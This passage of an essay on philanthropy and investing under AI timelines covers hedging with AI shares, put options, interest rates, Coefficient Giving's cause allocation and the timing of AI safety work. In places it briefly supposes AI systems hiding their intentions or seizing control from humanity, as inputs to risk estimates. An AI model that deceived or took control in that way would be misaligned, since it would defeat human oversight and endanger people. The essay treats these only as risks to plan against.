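Dickens also found several conditions that would reverse the result. If AI progress has a standard deviation of 20%, hedging beats the global mixture at a correlation of 0.25. The required correlation rises to 0.3 at a standard deviation of 15%, and to 0.5 at 10%. Donors who can't borrow should probably hedge, since they can't get the 10% return. AI shares would also be the better choice if the market underestimated AI, and in one version of the model they had to beat the market by only one percentage point a year. But hedging did worse than a more ambitious portfolio of shares with features that have tended to bring higher returns, even on optimistic assumptions about volatility and correlation. Dickens estimated a 70% chance that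 AI safety donors should not hedge with their next dollar.

Much of the advantage in this model comes from cheap borrowing. On 4 December 2026, two-year American government bonds paid 4.8%. If a donor had to pay 5% to borrow and the global mixture still returned 5%, borrowing would add nothing. Expected returns on other assets usually rise with interest rates, so the advantage has probably not vanished, but anyone using the model today should update the numbers.

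Borrowing is also dangerous when an investor's assets all fall together. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, borrowed heavily to buy shares in AI companies. When the shares fell in July 2026, its banks demanded more collateral and it had to sell much of its portfolio to a competitor, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, so it must have multiplied its investors' money more than fivefold in the first half of the year.

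Many AI shares had rebounded within weeks of the July fall, according to the German broadcaster DW. An investor without debts could have waited. Aschenbrenner has since told investors that his policy is "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never", according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). Following the Kelly rule would lead to much the same policy.

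AI shares worked poorly as a hedge in autumn 2026. In November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates for powerful AI earlier, but donors who held chip shares to have more money if powerful AI came sooner would have seen those shares fall. Two months don't establish a correlation, and over the whole year AI progressed quickly and chip shares rose quickly. But a donor who needs the money in a particular month can't count on the shares being up then.

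### An estimate that favours hedging, and the cost of volatility

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum built a simpler model that supports hedging. It assumes that if transformative AI comes early, AI shares return 20% a year for ten years and money is then ten times as useful. If AI comes late, the shares do worse than the market, so their average return across both cases is no higher than that of other investments. With logarithmic returns, the AI portfolio is worth as much to a donor as an extra 2% a year.

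Another commenter objected that the model ignored volatility. An investment that gains 30% one year and loses 30% the next has an average return of zero, but it turns $100 into $91. The loss from these swings is roughly half the square of the volatility. Suppose the whole market has a volatility of 15% and grows at 5% a year in the long run. If AI shares have the same average yearly return but a volatility of 30%, they grow at only:

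5% + 0.15²/2 − 0.30²/2 ≈ 1.6%

This correction turned the benefit of 2% a year into a loss of 1.1%. The commenter was only about 60% sure of the calculation, and the result is sensitive to how much more useful money would be in the early case, which nobody knows. If money were a hundred times as useful instead of ten times, hedging would be worth 24% a year even after the correction.

Both figures are also for a donor who puts everything into AI shares. The damage from volatility grows with the square of the amount at risk, so it is very small for a small holding. One commenter used a computer to find the best mixture, which was 8% in AI shares and the rest in the global market. The inputs were fairly arbitrary, but small holdings like this are to be expected when the hedge is weak and returns diminish.

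### Should people who fear catastrophe bet against the market?

Tyler Cowen thinks people who fear AI should bet on a market fall. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he recommends spending "5k or 10k a year" on put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price and so become valuable if the market falls far enough. He would choose puts that pay only after a very large fall, because they are cheap, and keep the rest of the portfolio invested as usual. If the catastrophe never comes, buyers can think of the money as spent on insurance they didn't need.

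Cowen's post quotes the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously and sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Chivers says betting against the market would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Cowen replies that most bad scenarios would include frightening events along the way, so the owner of a put could cash in well before the end. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he had argued that anyone who expects no market fall before the catastrophe is predicting that years of new evidence will persuade no more investors, which he takes as a sign of a weak argument.

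Cowen is right to recommend puts over ordinary short selling, in which an investor borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less. Suppose an investor shorts $100 of an index that rises 15% a year for five years during an AI boom and then halves. At the peak, the investor has lost $101 and has probably had to close the position. Even an investor who held on would make nothing, because the crash only brings the index back to about $101. A put buyer cannot lose more than the price of the puts, and can buy new ones each year with a strike price that keeps up with the market.

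The puts still have to pay while money is useful. Suppose Gita thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. In half of those cases, she expects the market to crash early enough for her to spend the proceeds. She buys $5,000 of puts every year, or $50,000 in all. To break even on the catastrophe alone, she needs them to pay:

$50,000 / 0.05 = $1 million

That is 200 times what she spends in the year of the crash. Puts also pay in ordinary crashes, but their price already includes the market's estimate of those. Gita can expect to gain on average only if she thinks a large fall is more likely than other investors do. She may believe that AI might kill everyone without believing that, particularly if she expects a boom first.

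The puts make more sense for her if she would use the payout to help prevent the disaster. If a dollar did ten times as much good during a crisis, a payout of $100,000, or 20 times a year's spending on puts, would be enough. Buying a few puts is therefore sensible for someone who expects a clear warning, time to act on it, and something worth funding. Someone who expects AI to hide its intentions until the end would be wasting the money. Cowen finds that view suspicious, but investors who became much more frightened of AI could still keep their shares if the companies were making enormous profits.

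The autumn's fall would not have helped much either. The Nasdaq was about 12% below its peak in December, so an option to sell at 30% below the peak would still not have been worth using. The fall also had the wrong cause for Gita's purposes, since investors were worried about AI companies' revenue rather than afraid of their products.

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) replies to Cowen that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia. He argues that the opposite of their view, in financial terms, is that AI is a bubble. Cowen doesn't accept such investments as proof of sincerity, because they should earn a normal return even if the belief behind them is wrong. That is fair for ordinary shares, but Yglesias also knows people who recommend call options that pay only if the whole market rises very quickly.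 These become worthless if it doesn't, so they are as costly a test of belief as Cowen's puts.

### What interest rates suggest about AI

Another approach is to infer investors' beliefs about AI from real interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that people have less reason to save if they expect to die soon, or if they expect to be much richer later and would rather borrow to spend some of that money now. If many investors expected either outcome, lenders would be scarce and real interest rates would rise. In a forum post, Chow and colleagues argue that real rates were too low for investors to hold such expectations widely, and that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

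The 2025 paper *Pricing Transformative AI* explains why this could work even for US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection with AI. Their prices depend on how much people will value an extra dollar in the future, and AI could change that for everyone.

The size of the effect depends on how likely investors think transformation is. Imagine a bond that pays $100 in ten years, after inflation. If there is a 30% chance that the $100 will be worthless to its owner, because everyone is either fabulously rich or dead, the bond should lose up to 30% of its price. It can't lose more, because it is worth as much as before in the other 70% of cases. For a credence of p, the most that AI can add to the ten-year real interest rate is:

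−ln(1 − p) / 10

For p = 30%, this comes to 3.6 points a year. The table also shows a milder case in which people end up ten times as rich as today, so an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to them. Without AI, they would have become 2% richer each year.

| Investors' credence in transformation within ten years | Most it can add to the real rate | Added if people become ten times as rich |
|---|---|---|
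| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 30% | 3.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 70% | 12.0 points | 9.5 points |

Interest rates have risen to levels consistent with more belief that AI will soon transform the world. On 4 December 2026, ten-year American government bonds paid 5.02% before inflation. If investors expect inflation of 2.5%, the real rate is about 2.5%. It is hard to know what the real rate would have been without AI. If it would have been 1%, the extra 1.5 points would imply a credence of about 16% in the milder case. If it would have been 2%, the credence would be about 6%, and if 2.5%, AI has had no effect on the rate. Inflation, government borrowing and central banks all move interest rates by amounts of this size.

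The theory itself is also open to doubt. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mostly brings new medicines, for example, people can't borrow to enjoy them before they exist. People who fear extinction may still hold on to their savings in case they survive. A bond trader who is sure the world will end has little to gain from correcting the market, because there would be no time to spend the profit.

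### How much to learn from a market price

These figures suggest that the bond market is strong evidence against confident forecasts of transformation but only weak evidence against moderate ones. If investors were 70% sure of transformation within ten years, real rates should be many points higher than they are. But nobody could tell from a yield of 5% whether investors give it a 2% chance or a 15% chance. Someone who thinks transformation is 80% likely therefore has to explain what investors are missing, while someone at 30% might reasonably lower their estimate by a few percentage points, depending on how much thought they believe bond traders have given to AI.

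Share prices are harder to interpret because they reflect particular companies' profits as well as AI's progress. Cowen expects AI to keep advancing even if one or more big AI companies go bankrupt, much as the internet kept growing after the dot-com crash. A fall in AI shares might mean that AI is disappointing, that competition has made it cheap, or that investors had borrowed too much. The fund Situational Awareness, for example, nearly collapsed in July mostly because of its debts, which gave donors little reason to lower their credence in transformative AI.

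The interest rate argument has a more practical use for an investor like Norway. Bonds should gain in an AI crash, if central banks cut rates, and lose in an AI boom, if rates rise. Shares should do the reverse. An ordinary mix of the two therefore gives some protection against both, and the investor doesn't have to predict which will happen. The danger is that shares and bonds could fall together if investors lose faith in AI companies while interest rates rise for other reasons. This happened to Norway in a mild form in the autumn of 2026.

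## Foundations that fund causes other than AI

A foundation that pays for both AI safety research and malaria nets has no common unit for what it achieves, so it can't easily calculate which grant is better. Norway's fund, by contrast, can value everything it owns in kroner. The foundation also has to decide how much a moderate credence in transformative AI should change its work on health, climate or animals.

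Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has worked on these questions for a decade. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving funds AI safety, global health, farm animal welfare and several other causes, an approach it calls worldview diversification.

### Why divide the money at all

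Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's founders, explained the approach in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). A worldview is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. The beliefs may be about facts, morality or how to reason when both are unclear. The foundation puts a substantial amount of money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, rather than putting it all behind the one with the highest expected value.

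Karnofsky began with the case against doing this. He estimated that malaria nets bought a year of human life for about $100, and that campaigns against battery cages bought the equivalent of a year of hen life for about a cent. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if the two years matter equally, and none if hens don't matter. Even a donor who sees only a 1% chance that the years matter equally should expect the campaigns to do 100 times as much good per dollar. A foundation, like Carla, also can't go bankrupt by failing to help anyone.

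His main answer was diminishing returns. He guessed that once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause such as AI safety, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does five units of good if spent on the best one and one unit if spent on any of the others. An even split does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while spending everything on the best worldview does 2 × 5 = 10.

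However, the even split is not the best one. The table shows how the best split changes with the size of the best worldview's lead, assuming that Karnofsky's guess about returns holds at every level of spending.

| Best worldview compared with each of the other nine | Good from funding only the best | Good from an even split | Good from the ideal split | Share for the best worldview in the ideal split |
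|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as good | 4 | 11 | 11.2 | 23% |
| 5 times | 10 | 14 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 20 times | 40 | 29 | 43.4 | 89% |
| 100 times | 200 | 109 | 201.7 | 99% |

Diminishing returns therefore justify substantially dividing the money only when the worldviews are fairly close in expected value. Karnofsky accepted this and thought they were close, mainly because he distrusted calculations in which one came out thousands of times better than the rest.

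Karnofsky also offered a reason for spreading money across causes that doesn't require comparing them. If people with different values made an agreement before they knew which of them would become rich, they might agree that the rich one would support everyone's favourite cause. If his guess about returns is right, a rich person who spread the money over ten causes would do half as much good for their own cause as they would by funding it alone, and far more for the other nine.

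Another reason was option value. A foundation that has spent years hiring staff and getting to know a field can expand quickly if it changes its mind. AI safety is a decent example. The foundation's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* quotes Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 AI safety researchers at a time. In 2025 it was able to raise its technical AI safety grants from $46 million to $157 million in a single year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). This is the foundation's own account of its successes, and other early grants may have led nowhere.

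Like Snowden, Karnofsky recommended splitting only to large funders. He did not recommend it even to someone giving $100,000 a year, and he advised against it for anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the others.

### How the foundation sets the shares

At first, Open Philanthropy did not set fixed shares for each cause. It funded each one until returns seemed to fall steeply, and roughly compared grants with giving cash to poor people. In January 2018, it published a plan to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for choosing grants. It expected to put at least 50% into buckets for the long-term future. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which helps poor people in ways that need no speculative argument. It also wanted to spend at least $50 million a year on policy and $50 million on scientific research, partly to build expertise.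 Staff would debate the numbers, and the funders would make the final decision.

Coefficient Giving soon used the 10% share as the starting point for its 2018 donation to the charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, ranked highest. It settled on $64 million.

Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. The foundation now says its best argument for diversifying is that these worldviews have no shared scale. It divides money according to how credible it finds each overall, and doesn't claim to have a precise formula.

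### What it has spent

No complete public record shows the foundation's spending by cause. Its grants database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, and those other donors provided about 15% of the total in 2024. The table below therefore combines several sources. The figures for 2017 to 2024 come from a count on the forum LessWrong, quoted by Longterm Wiki. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates AI safety spending for 2025 from public grants and gives an expected figure for 2026. The 2025 figure for people and animals comes from Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), and the 2026 total comes from Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

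| Period | All causes | AI safety | Global health and animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2024 | $2.8 billion | $336 million | – |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | About $400 million | Over $400 million |
| 2026, expected | About $2 billion | About $1 billion | At least $1 billion |

The 2026 row leaves nothing for biosecurity, science or housing, so either one of the figures is wrong or the foundation will pay some of the money in later years. But AI safety's share has clearly grown, from 12% before 2025 to about 40% in that year. If most of the money that didn't go to health and animals in 2025 went to AI and biosecurity, the foundation spent close to the 50% it planned in 2018 to spend on the long-term future.

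Health charities did not lose money as a result. In 2024, the foundation gave $87 million to charities that GiveWell recommended. It set aside $175 million for 2026, according to GiveWell, and later raised that to $1 billion. In November it promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). With the total growing this fast, the foundation has not had to show which cause it would cut if it became more confident that transformative AI was near.

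Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the March 2026 letter that people who expected transformative AI soon had predicted the past year much better than he had, and that fast AI progress increasingly looked like the default.

### Does AI deserve nearly everything?

Some critics think the foundation still gives far too little to AI. A common argument is that an enormous number of people might live in the future. If AI could end humanity, preventing that might therefore be worth so much that it would remain the best use of money even if the argument had a 99% chance of being wrong. This view belongs in or beyond the bottom row of the table of ten worldviews, where 99% or more of the money should go to one cause.

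The critics don't need to rely on future generations, though. Suppose the 8 billion people alive today have 40 years left on average, or 320 billion years of life between them. At the 2016 price of $100 for a year of life, $1 billion spent on malaria nets buys 10 million years. The same money spent on AI safety would save as many if it reduced the chance of human extinction by:

10 million / 320 billion ≈ 0.003 percentage points

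Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone might well believe that $1 billion could reduce that chance to 4.99%. AI safety would then do about three times as much good per dollar as malaria nets, even counting only people alive today.

Open Philanthropy's reply to calculations of this kind was that one reason to favour proven charities is distrust of speculative estimates, which have a poor reputation. Using another such estimate to test that distrust assumes that the distrust is wrong. Nobody has measured how much $1 billion reduces the risk from AI, and some AI safety grants might even increase it.

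This reply justifies keeping some money with charities whose results are easier to check, but it doesn't justify using a different AI timeline for each bucket. People may never agree on how much a hen's welfare matters, but whether transformative AI will arrive soon is a factual question, and a foundation that thinks there is a 30% chance of it should use 30% in every department. The 2018 plan partly reflected this, since work on catastrophic risks might qualify for money from the bucket concerned only with people alive today.

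### Are the shares arbitrary?

Other critics accept that the money should be divided but can't see where the percentages come from. The foundation has largely conceded the point. Its 2018 plan considered an even split between two worldviews and called it "blunt and unprincipled". Each worldview's share under an even split also depends on how many worldviews are counted. The foundation mainly weighed three in 2018 and lists four now, so the animal-inclusive view's equal share would have fallen from 33% to 25% even with no new evidence about animals.

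However, a single scale would be arbitrary too. Suppose the foundation gives a 50% chance to a view on which a hen is worth 1% of a human, and a 50% chance to a view on which a hen is worth almost nothing, say a billionth of a human. If it measures everything in human lives, a hen is worth about 0.5% of a human on average, and animal campaigns easily win. If it measures everything in hen lives, a human is worth 100 hens on the first view and a billion on the second, or about 500 million on average, and health charities win. Both calculations use the same credences, but their values for a hen relative to a human differ by a factor of more than two million.

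A foundation that spends by a single scale may also have to refuse extraordinary opportunities. In one of the 2018 examples, the foundation measures in human lives and finds that hen campaigns do the equivalent of five years of good per dollar. It then discovers a treatment for a rare disease that would do two years of good per dollar, about 1,000 times better than its usual health grants. If it followed the scale strictly, it would turn the treatment down because the hen campaigns do more good per dollar.

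Arbitrary shares may also do less harm than they seem to. In the table, the even split still achieves 89% of what the ideal split would when one worldview is five times as good as the others, but only 54% when it is 100 times as good. So the complaint about arbitrariness matters most if the first group of critics is right about AI.

Coefficient Giving accepts that its approach will not do the most good by any single standard, and says it might change course if one worldview came to dominate. But Berger's letter says the organization tries in practice to make each extra dollar do about the same amount of good within causes and sometimes across them, which would need at least a rough common scale.

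### A project that pays off in 20 years

Most charities have only one cause, so they don't have to choose between worldviews, but they still have to ask whether transformative AI will arrive before they finish their work.

Suppose a charity is funding a vaccine that will be ready in five years, and that it would be useless if transformative AI came first. With a 20% chance of that, the project keeps 80% of its value. For later dates, the simplest method is to assume the same chance of arrival every year. If that chance is h and the project pays off after t years, it keeps:

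(1 − h)^t

At 5% a year, a project keeps about 60% of its value if it pays off after 10 years and 36% if it pays off after 20.

A constant 5% yearly chance of transformative AI stays within a few percentage points of Toby Ord's timeline until 2038. But it implies less than a 1% chance that transformative AI takes more than a century, while Ord gives 10%. If his probabilities change smoothly in between, a 20-year project keeps about 43% of its value under his timeline, compared with 36% under the constant rate. The yearly chance falls in his timeline because each decade without transformative AI would be some evidence that it is hard to build. A charity with very long plans should therefore use a full timeline instead of a single rate.

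The discount is smaller for a project that does some good every year. The table compares two projects that would do the same total good over 20 years if transformative AI never came. One does a twentieth of it each year, and the other does it all at the end.

| Yearly chance of transformative AI | Chance within 5 years | Value kept if it pays every year | Value kept if it pays only at the end | How much better the late project must be |
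|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 81% | 67% | 1.2 times |
| 5% | 23% | 61% | 36% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 41% | 40% | 12% | 3.3 times |

Even someone who sees a 41% chance of transformative AI within five years should choose the late project if it would do four times as much good, though all-or-nothing reasoning would have led them to reject it.

The table assumes the charity spends all the money at the start. Many charities instead spend it year by year, which protects them further. If transformative AI arrived in 2035, a charity that distributes mosquito nets would not yet have spent its 2036 budget, so the chance of early arrival hardly changes what each dollar does. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation writes that AGI timelines don't matter to the daily work of making net distributions more efficient.

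### Are later benefits really worth nothing?

All these figures assume that a project achieves nothing once transformative AI has arrived. That is right if everyone is dead, or if AI would have solved the problem anyway. It is wrong for a good deal of charitable work. If S is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived when the project pays off, and v is the share of the benefit that survives its arrival, the project keeps:

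S + (1 − S) × v

The table applies this to four projects that pay off in 20 years, assuming a 5% yearly chance of transformative AI. The values of v are only illustrations.

| Project | v | Value kept |
|---|---|---|
| A vaccine that AI would have invented by then | 0 | 36% |
| A cut in emissions, in a world where AI makes carbon much cheaper to remove | 0.5 | 68% |
| A ban on cages that stays in force and that AI would not have brought about | 1 | 100% |
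| Rules that let companies sell cultivated meat, which AI makes much cheaper to develop | 2 | 164% |

Transformative AI makes the last project more valuable. A charity that applied the simple discount would cut its estimate of the project's value by nearly two-thirds, when it should raise it.

The assumption also affects charities whose benefits seem to come quickly. A net that saves a two-year-old from malaria may give the child 60 more years, most of them after any plausible date for transformative AI. If AI had a 5% chance of arriving each year and always killed everyone, the child would gain an average of only about 18 years. If it had a 10% chance of killing everyone when it arrived and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, the average would be about 56. For health charities, the chance that AI arrives may therefore matter much less than the chance that it is catastrophic.

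Estimating v is harder for work that depends on institutions, such as a campaign that needs a functioning parliament. Ord expects transformative AI to disrupt most plans, which is a reason to keep v low unless a charity can explain how its benefit would survive the disruption.

### Why AI rarely settles the choice for animal charities

Some animal advocates now prefer quick projects, such as paying for equipment that stuns farmed shrimp before slaughter, to slow ones, such as building up research on the welfare of wild animals. They say this is because they expect AI to transform the world soon. But slow projects were already risky, because they may need steady funding, political stability and officials who still care about the environment, and any of these could disappear long before the project produces results.

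Suppose a project will take 15 years and depends on five conditions, each with a 98% chance of lasting through any given year. Ignoring AI, the project has a 22% chance of success, so it has to be about 4.5 times as valuable as an immediate project to be worth choosing. If there is also a 5% chance each year of transformative AI, and this would make the project useless, the chance of success falls to 10% and the project has to be about ten times as valuable.

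AI changes the decision only if the slow project is between 4.5 and 10 times as valuable as the quick one. Below that range, the charity should have chosen the quick project anyway, and above it, the slow project is still the better choice. Someone who is more than 90% sure that AI will upend everything relevant to animals within the period is no longer very unsure, and would need the slow project to have a much larger advantage before choosing it.

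Quick projects have other advantages. A charity learns sooner whether they work, and the best ones may still need money if other funders aren't looking for them. But a large funder has a reason to keep spending a little on slow work. If a small field such as wild animal research lost all its funding, its researchers would leave, and rebuilding it later might cost much more than continuing to fund it.

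### Advice for grantmakers outside AI

In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (August 2026), Conrad, a grantmaker who works on alternatives to meat, argues that colleagues in causes other than AI are not taking their own AI timelines seriously. Conrad puts at least a 50% chance on transformative AI within one to six years, and is about 70% confident in some version of the argument. As a warning, Conrad recalls that global health and climate funders did not prepare properly for Donald Trump's return to the presidency, even though it had about a 50% chance of happening, and then saw the US government dismantle most of its aid agency and climate law.

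The advice is for people who don't plan to move into AI safety within the next year:

- Make more grants that would still be useful if transformative AI came soon. If AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, for example, regulation may become the main obstacle, so funders should work on regulation now.
- Look outside the current strategy for projects that would pay off enormously if transformative AI came soon, perhaps 10 to 100 times as much as a typical grant.
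- Follow AI news closely enough to recognise a turning point like March 2020 in the COVID pandemic.
- Use AI tools, for example to do ten times as much background research on each grant.
- Get to know people who work on AI, so that each group can call on the other in a crisis.

The second suggestion is the boldest. Suppose a grant is useless unless transformative AI arrives within five years. If the chance of that is 25%, the grant has to do four times as much good as a typical grant when AI does arrive in order to match it overall. If the chance is 60%, it has to do 1.7 times as much. These thresholds are low compared with Conrad's 10 to 100 times, but Conrad doesn't name any project that meets them, so a funder should probably ask for a specific proposal before setting aside a budget. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving had opened a call for proposals on global health and wellbeing in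 an era of transformative AI, which is a cheap way to find out whether such projects exist.

A commenter called Dicentra found it strange to adopt short timelines without reconsidering whether to work on AI instead. Conrad agreed that people should consider it but thought few would switch, partly because they know their own fields best and AI safety groups can hire experienced people from within AI. Conrad also admitted that staying might be a form of denial. Expertise is a reasonable justification for staying if a grantmaker has spent 15 years in animal welfare, but a much weaker one for someone who started last year.

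Conrad thinks these grantmakers are preparing best for a surge of money from AI fortunes. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Smith reports an estimate, made before Anthropic went public, that Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion of new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give roughly as much as four or five Gates Foundations.

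That prospect is already changing when health charities get their money. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) describes its extra spending on health as a temporary surge, meant partly to build organisations that can use the new money well. If many more donors are coming, a dollar may do more good before they arrive than after, so a health funder has a reason to give sooner even if it doesn't expect AI to transform medicine. But a charity that hires in expectation of a windfall in 2028 is relying on the price of AI shares, and may have to lay off the new staff if the shares crash.

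## AI safety groups dividing work between early and late arrival

The date when transformative AI arrives affects both whether an AI safety group's work is ready in time and how much difference that work can make (its leverage). The most probable date is therefore not necessarily the best one to plan for. With linear returns, Carla did best to bet on an early arrival that she thought unlikely, but only because she assumed that early work had three times the leverage of late work. People who have tried to estimate the real ratio disagree about whether early work has any advantage.

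### Three dates and two kinds of benefit

In January 2026, Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill published a note for Forethought comparing three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If it happens by 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably do it, progress will then be very fast, and governments will have prepared little. By 2035, China might be ahead, and institutions will have had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation will probably be slower.

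Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways to help. People can reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. They can also improve the future that follows if there is no takeover, for example by making it harder for a small group to use AI in a coup. Each benefit is a product of two numbers:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

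trajectory impact = increase in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

Preventing an AI takeover is worth more on a timeline where the future would otherwise go well. To compare timelines, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the probabilities of getting past four other dangers, assuming no takeover, and multiplied the four probabilities together. The table gives Taylor's estimate first and MacAskill's second.

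| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values having power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later mistakes in reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
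| All four, as given in the note | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 14% / 4.3% |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor, but both think the future is worth most on the middle timeline. It is worth 29% more than on the short one by Taylor's numbers and 54% more by MacAskill's, which they summarise as 30% to 50%. The advantage over the long timeline is 93% for Taylor and 58% for MacAskill. (Taylor's four chances for 2045 actually multiply to 16%, not 14%, which would cut the 93% to about 75%.)

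Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if automation came in 2035 would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if it came in 2027 to do as much good. This comparison doesn't account for how likely each date is. Suppose Hugo, a safety researcher, gives the short timeline (2027) a 15% chance and the middle one (2035) a 30% chance. He should work on the short timeline only if he could reduce the risk there by at least 2.6 to 3 points for every point on the middle one.

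Taylor and MacAskill think researchers and policy specialists who already know the field may well meet the condition without the adjustment for probability, and should focus on short timelines. If time is short, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and tens of billions of dollars will be hard to spend well in a hurry. They therefore advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. They tentatively suggest that people who want to improve the future after a successful transition focus on dates closer to 2045, since a takeover is less likely to make their work pointless if the transition comes then.

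The authors call this a rough research note, and say that repeating the exercise on another day could easily rank the short timeline first. This may be because most of the table's gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. Taylor calls those numbers guesses, and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the last row. Using only the first two rows, the future is worth just 4% to 6% more on the middle timeline.

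The note is also nearly a year old. According to the AI Futures Project's November forecast, automation in 2027 is more likely than it seemed in January, but only 13 months of that period remain, so a new project can achieve less in the time left.

### Arguments for each date

If transformative AI arrived early, fewer people would have time to get involved, so each person already working on AI safety would matter more. Conditions would also be easier to predict, since a researcher planning for 2027 knows roughly which companies and methods will matter and who will be president. A group that prepares for early arrival and turns out to be wrong has time to change its plans, but a group that prepares for 2045 may have no time to do so if AI arrives sooner.

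The best argument for focusing on late arrival is that the field's resources are growing. Taylor and MacAskill put the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, at 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, the community would have between two and six times as many resources at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027. Some work also has to happen in sequence. Putting ten times as many people to work on a treaty doesn't make governments that distrust each other agree ten times faster, and a student can't supervise doctoral research before finishing a doctorate.

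Politics may be another reason to wait. Someone who thinks the present American government will reject strict AI rules might hope for more from a later one. But AI safety researchers could lose influence in the meantime, because their close ties with today's leading companies would be worth much less if a government project or a Chinese company took the lead.

The level of danger can be a reason to focus on either early or late arrival. If AI takeover is unlikely overall, most of the risk may come from unusually early arrival, when nobody is ready. Someone who thinks early arrival would almost certainly be fatal might instead focus on later arrival, when disaster could still be prevented.

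In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. People's positions affect how much influence they would have if AI arrived early or late, so a field can divide its work sensibly without anyone changing their forecast.

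### A book that takes five years

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord was already worried that it was too late when he began *The Precipice*, his book about the largest risks to humanity. It came out in time, and people who work on those risks tell him that it inspired them to do so. He then thought it was too late for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

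The arithmetic is sound, though one book coming out in time doesn't show that the next one will. As with a charity's slow projects, the discount only means that the work has to be better than the alternative, and this book would have to be at least 1.25 times as good. Ord adds that direct work on AI safety is probably worth more now than later, because fewer people are doing it now. If that doubled the value of the alternative, the book would have to be 2.5 times as good, or four times as good for someone who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years.

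Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. His example of slow growth is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill started in 2009 to encourage people to donate more. Over 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord says this has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have done.

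The main reply is that work aimed at short timelines is also useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at long timelines is often useless if AI arrives early. Forethought's note partly agrees, since researchers who gather to work on an urgent problem can move on to others. Suppose there is a 30% chance of early arrival, each kind of work does one unit of good if its own date is right, and early work keeps a share s of its value if AI comes late. Early work is better when:

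0.3 + 0.7s > 0.7

This is true when s is above 57%. Probably only some work keeps that much of its value. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes that the field's stock of research loses about 3% of its value a year, but that its influence over AI developers loses about 25%, because the developers it knows may fall behind. After nine years, 76% of the research would be left but only 11% of the influence. On these guesses, a general technical result would keep enough of its value, but a good relationship with one company would not. Research tied to particular systems may also lose too much. Cook guessed that only 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if human-level AI took until 2050.

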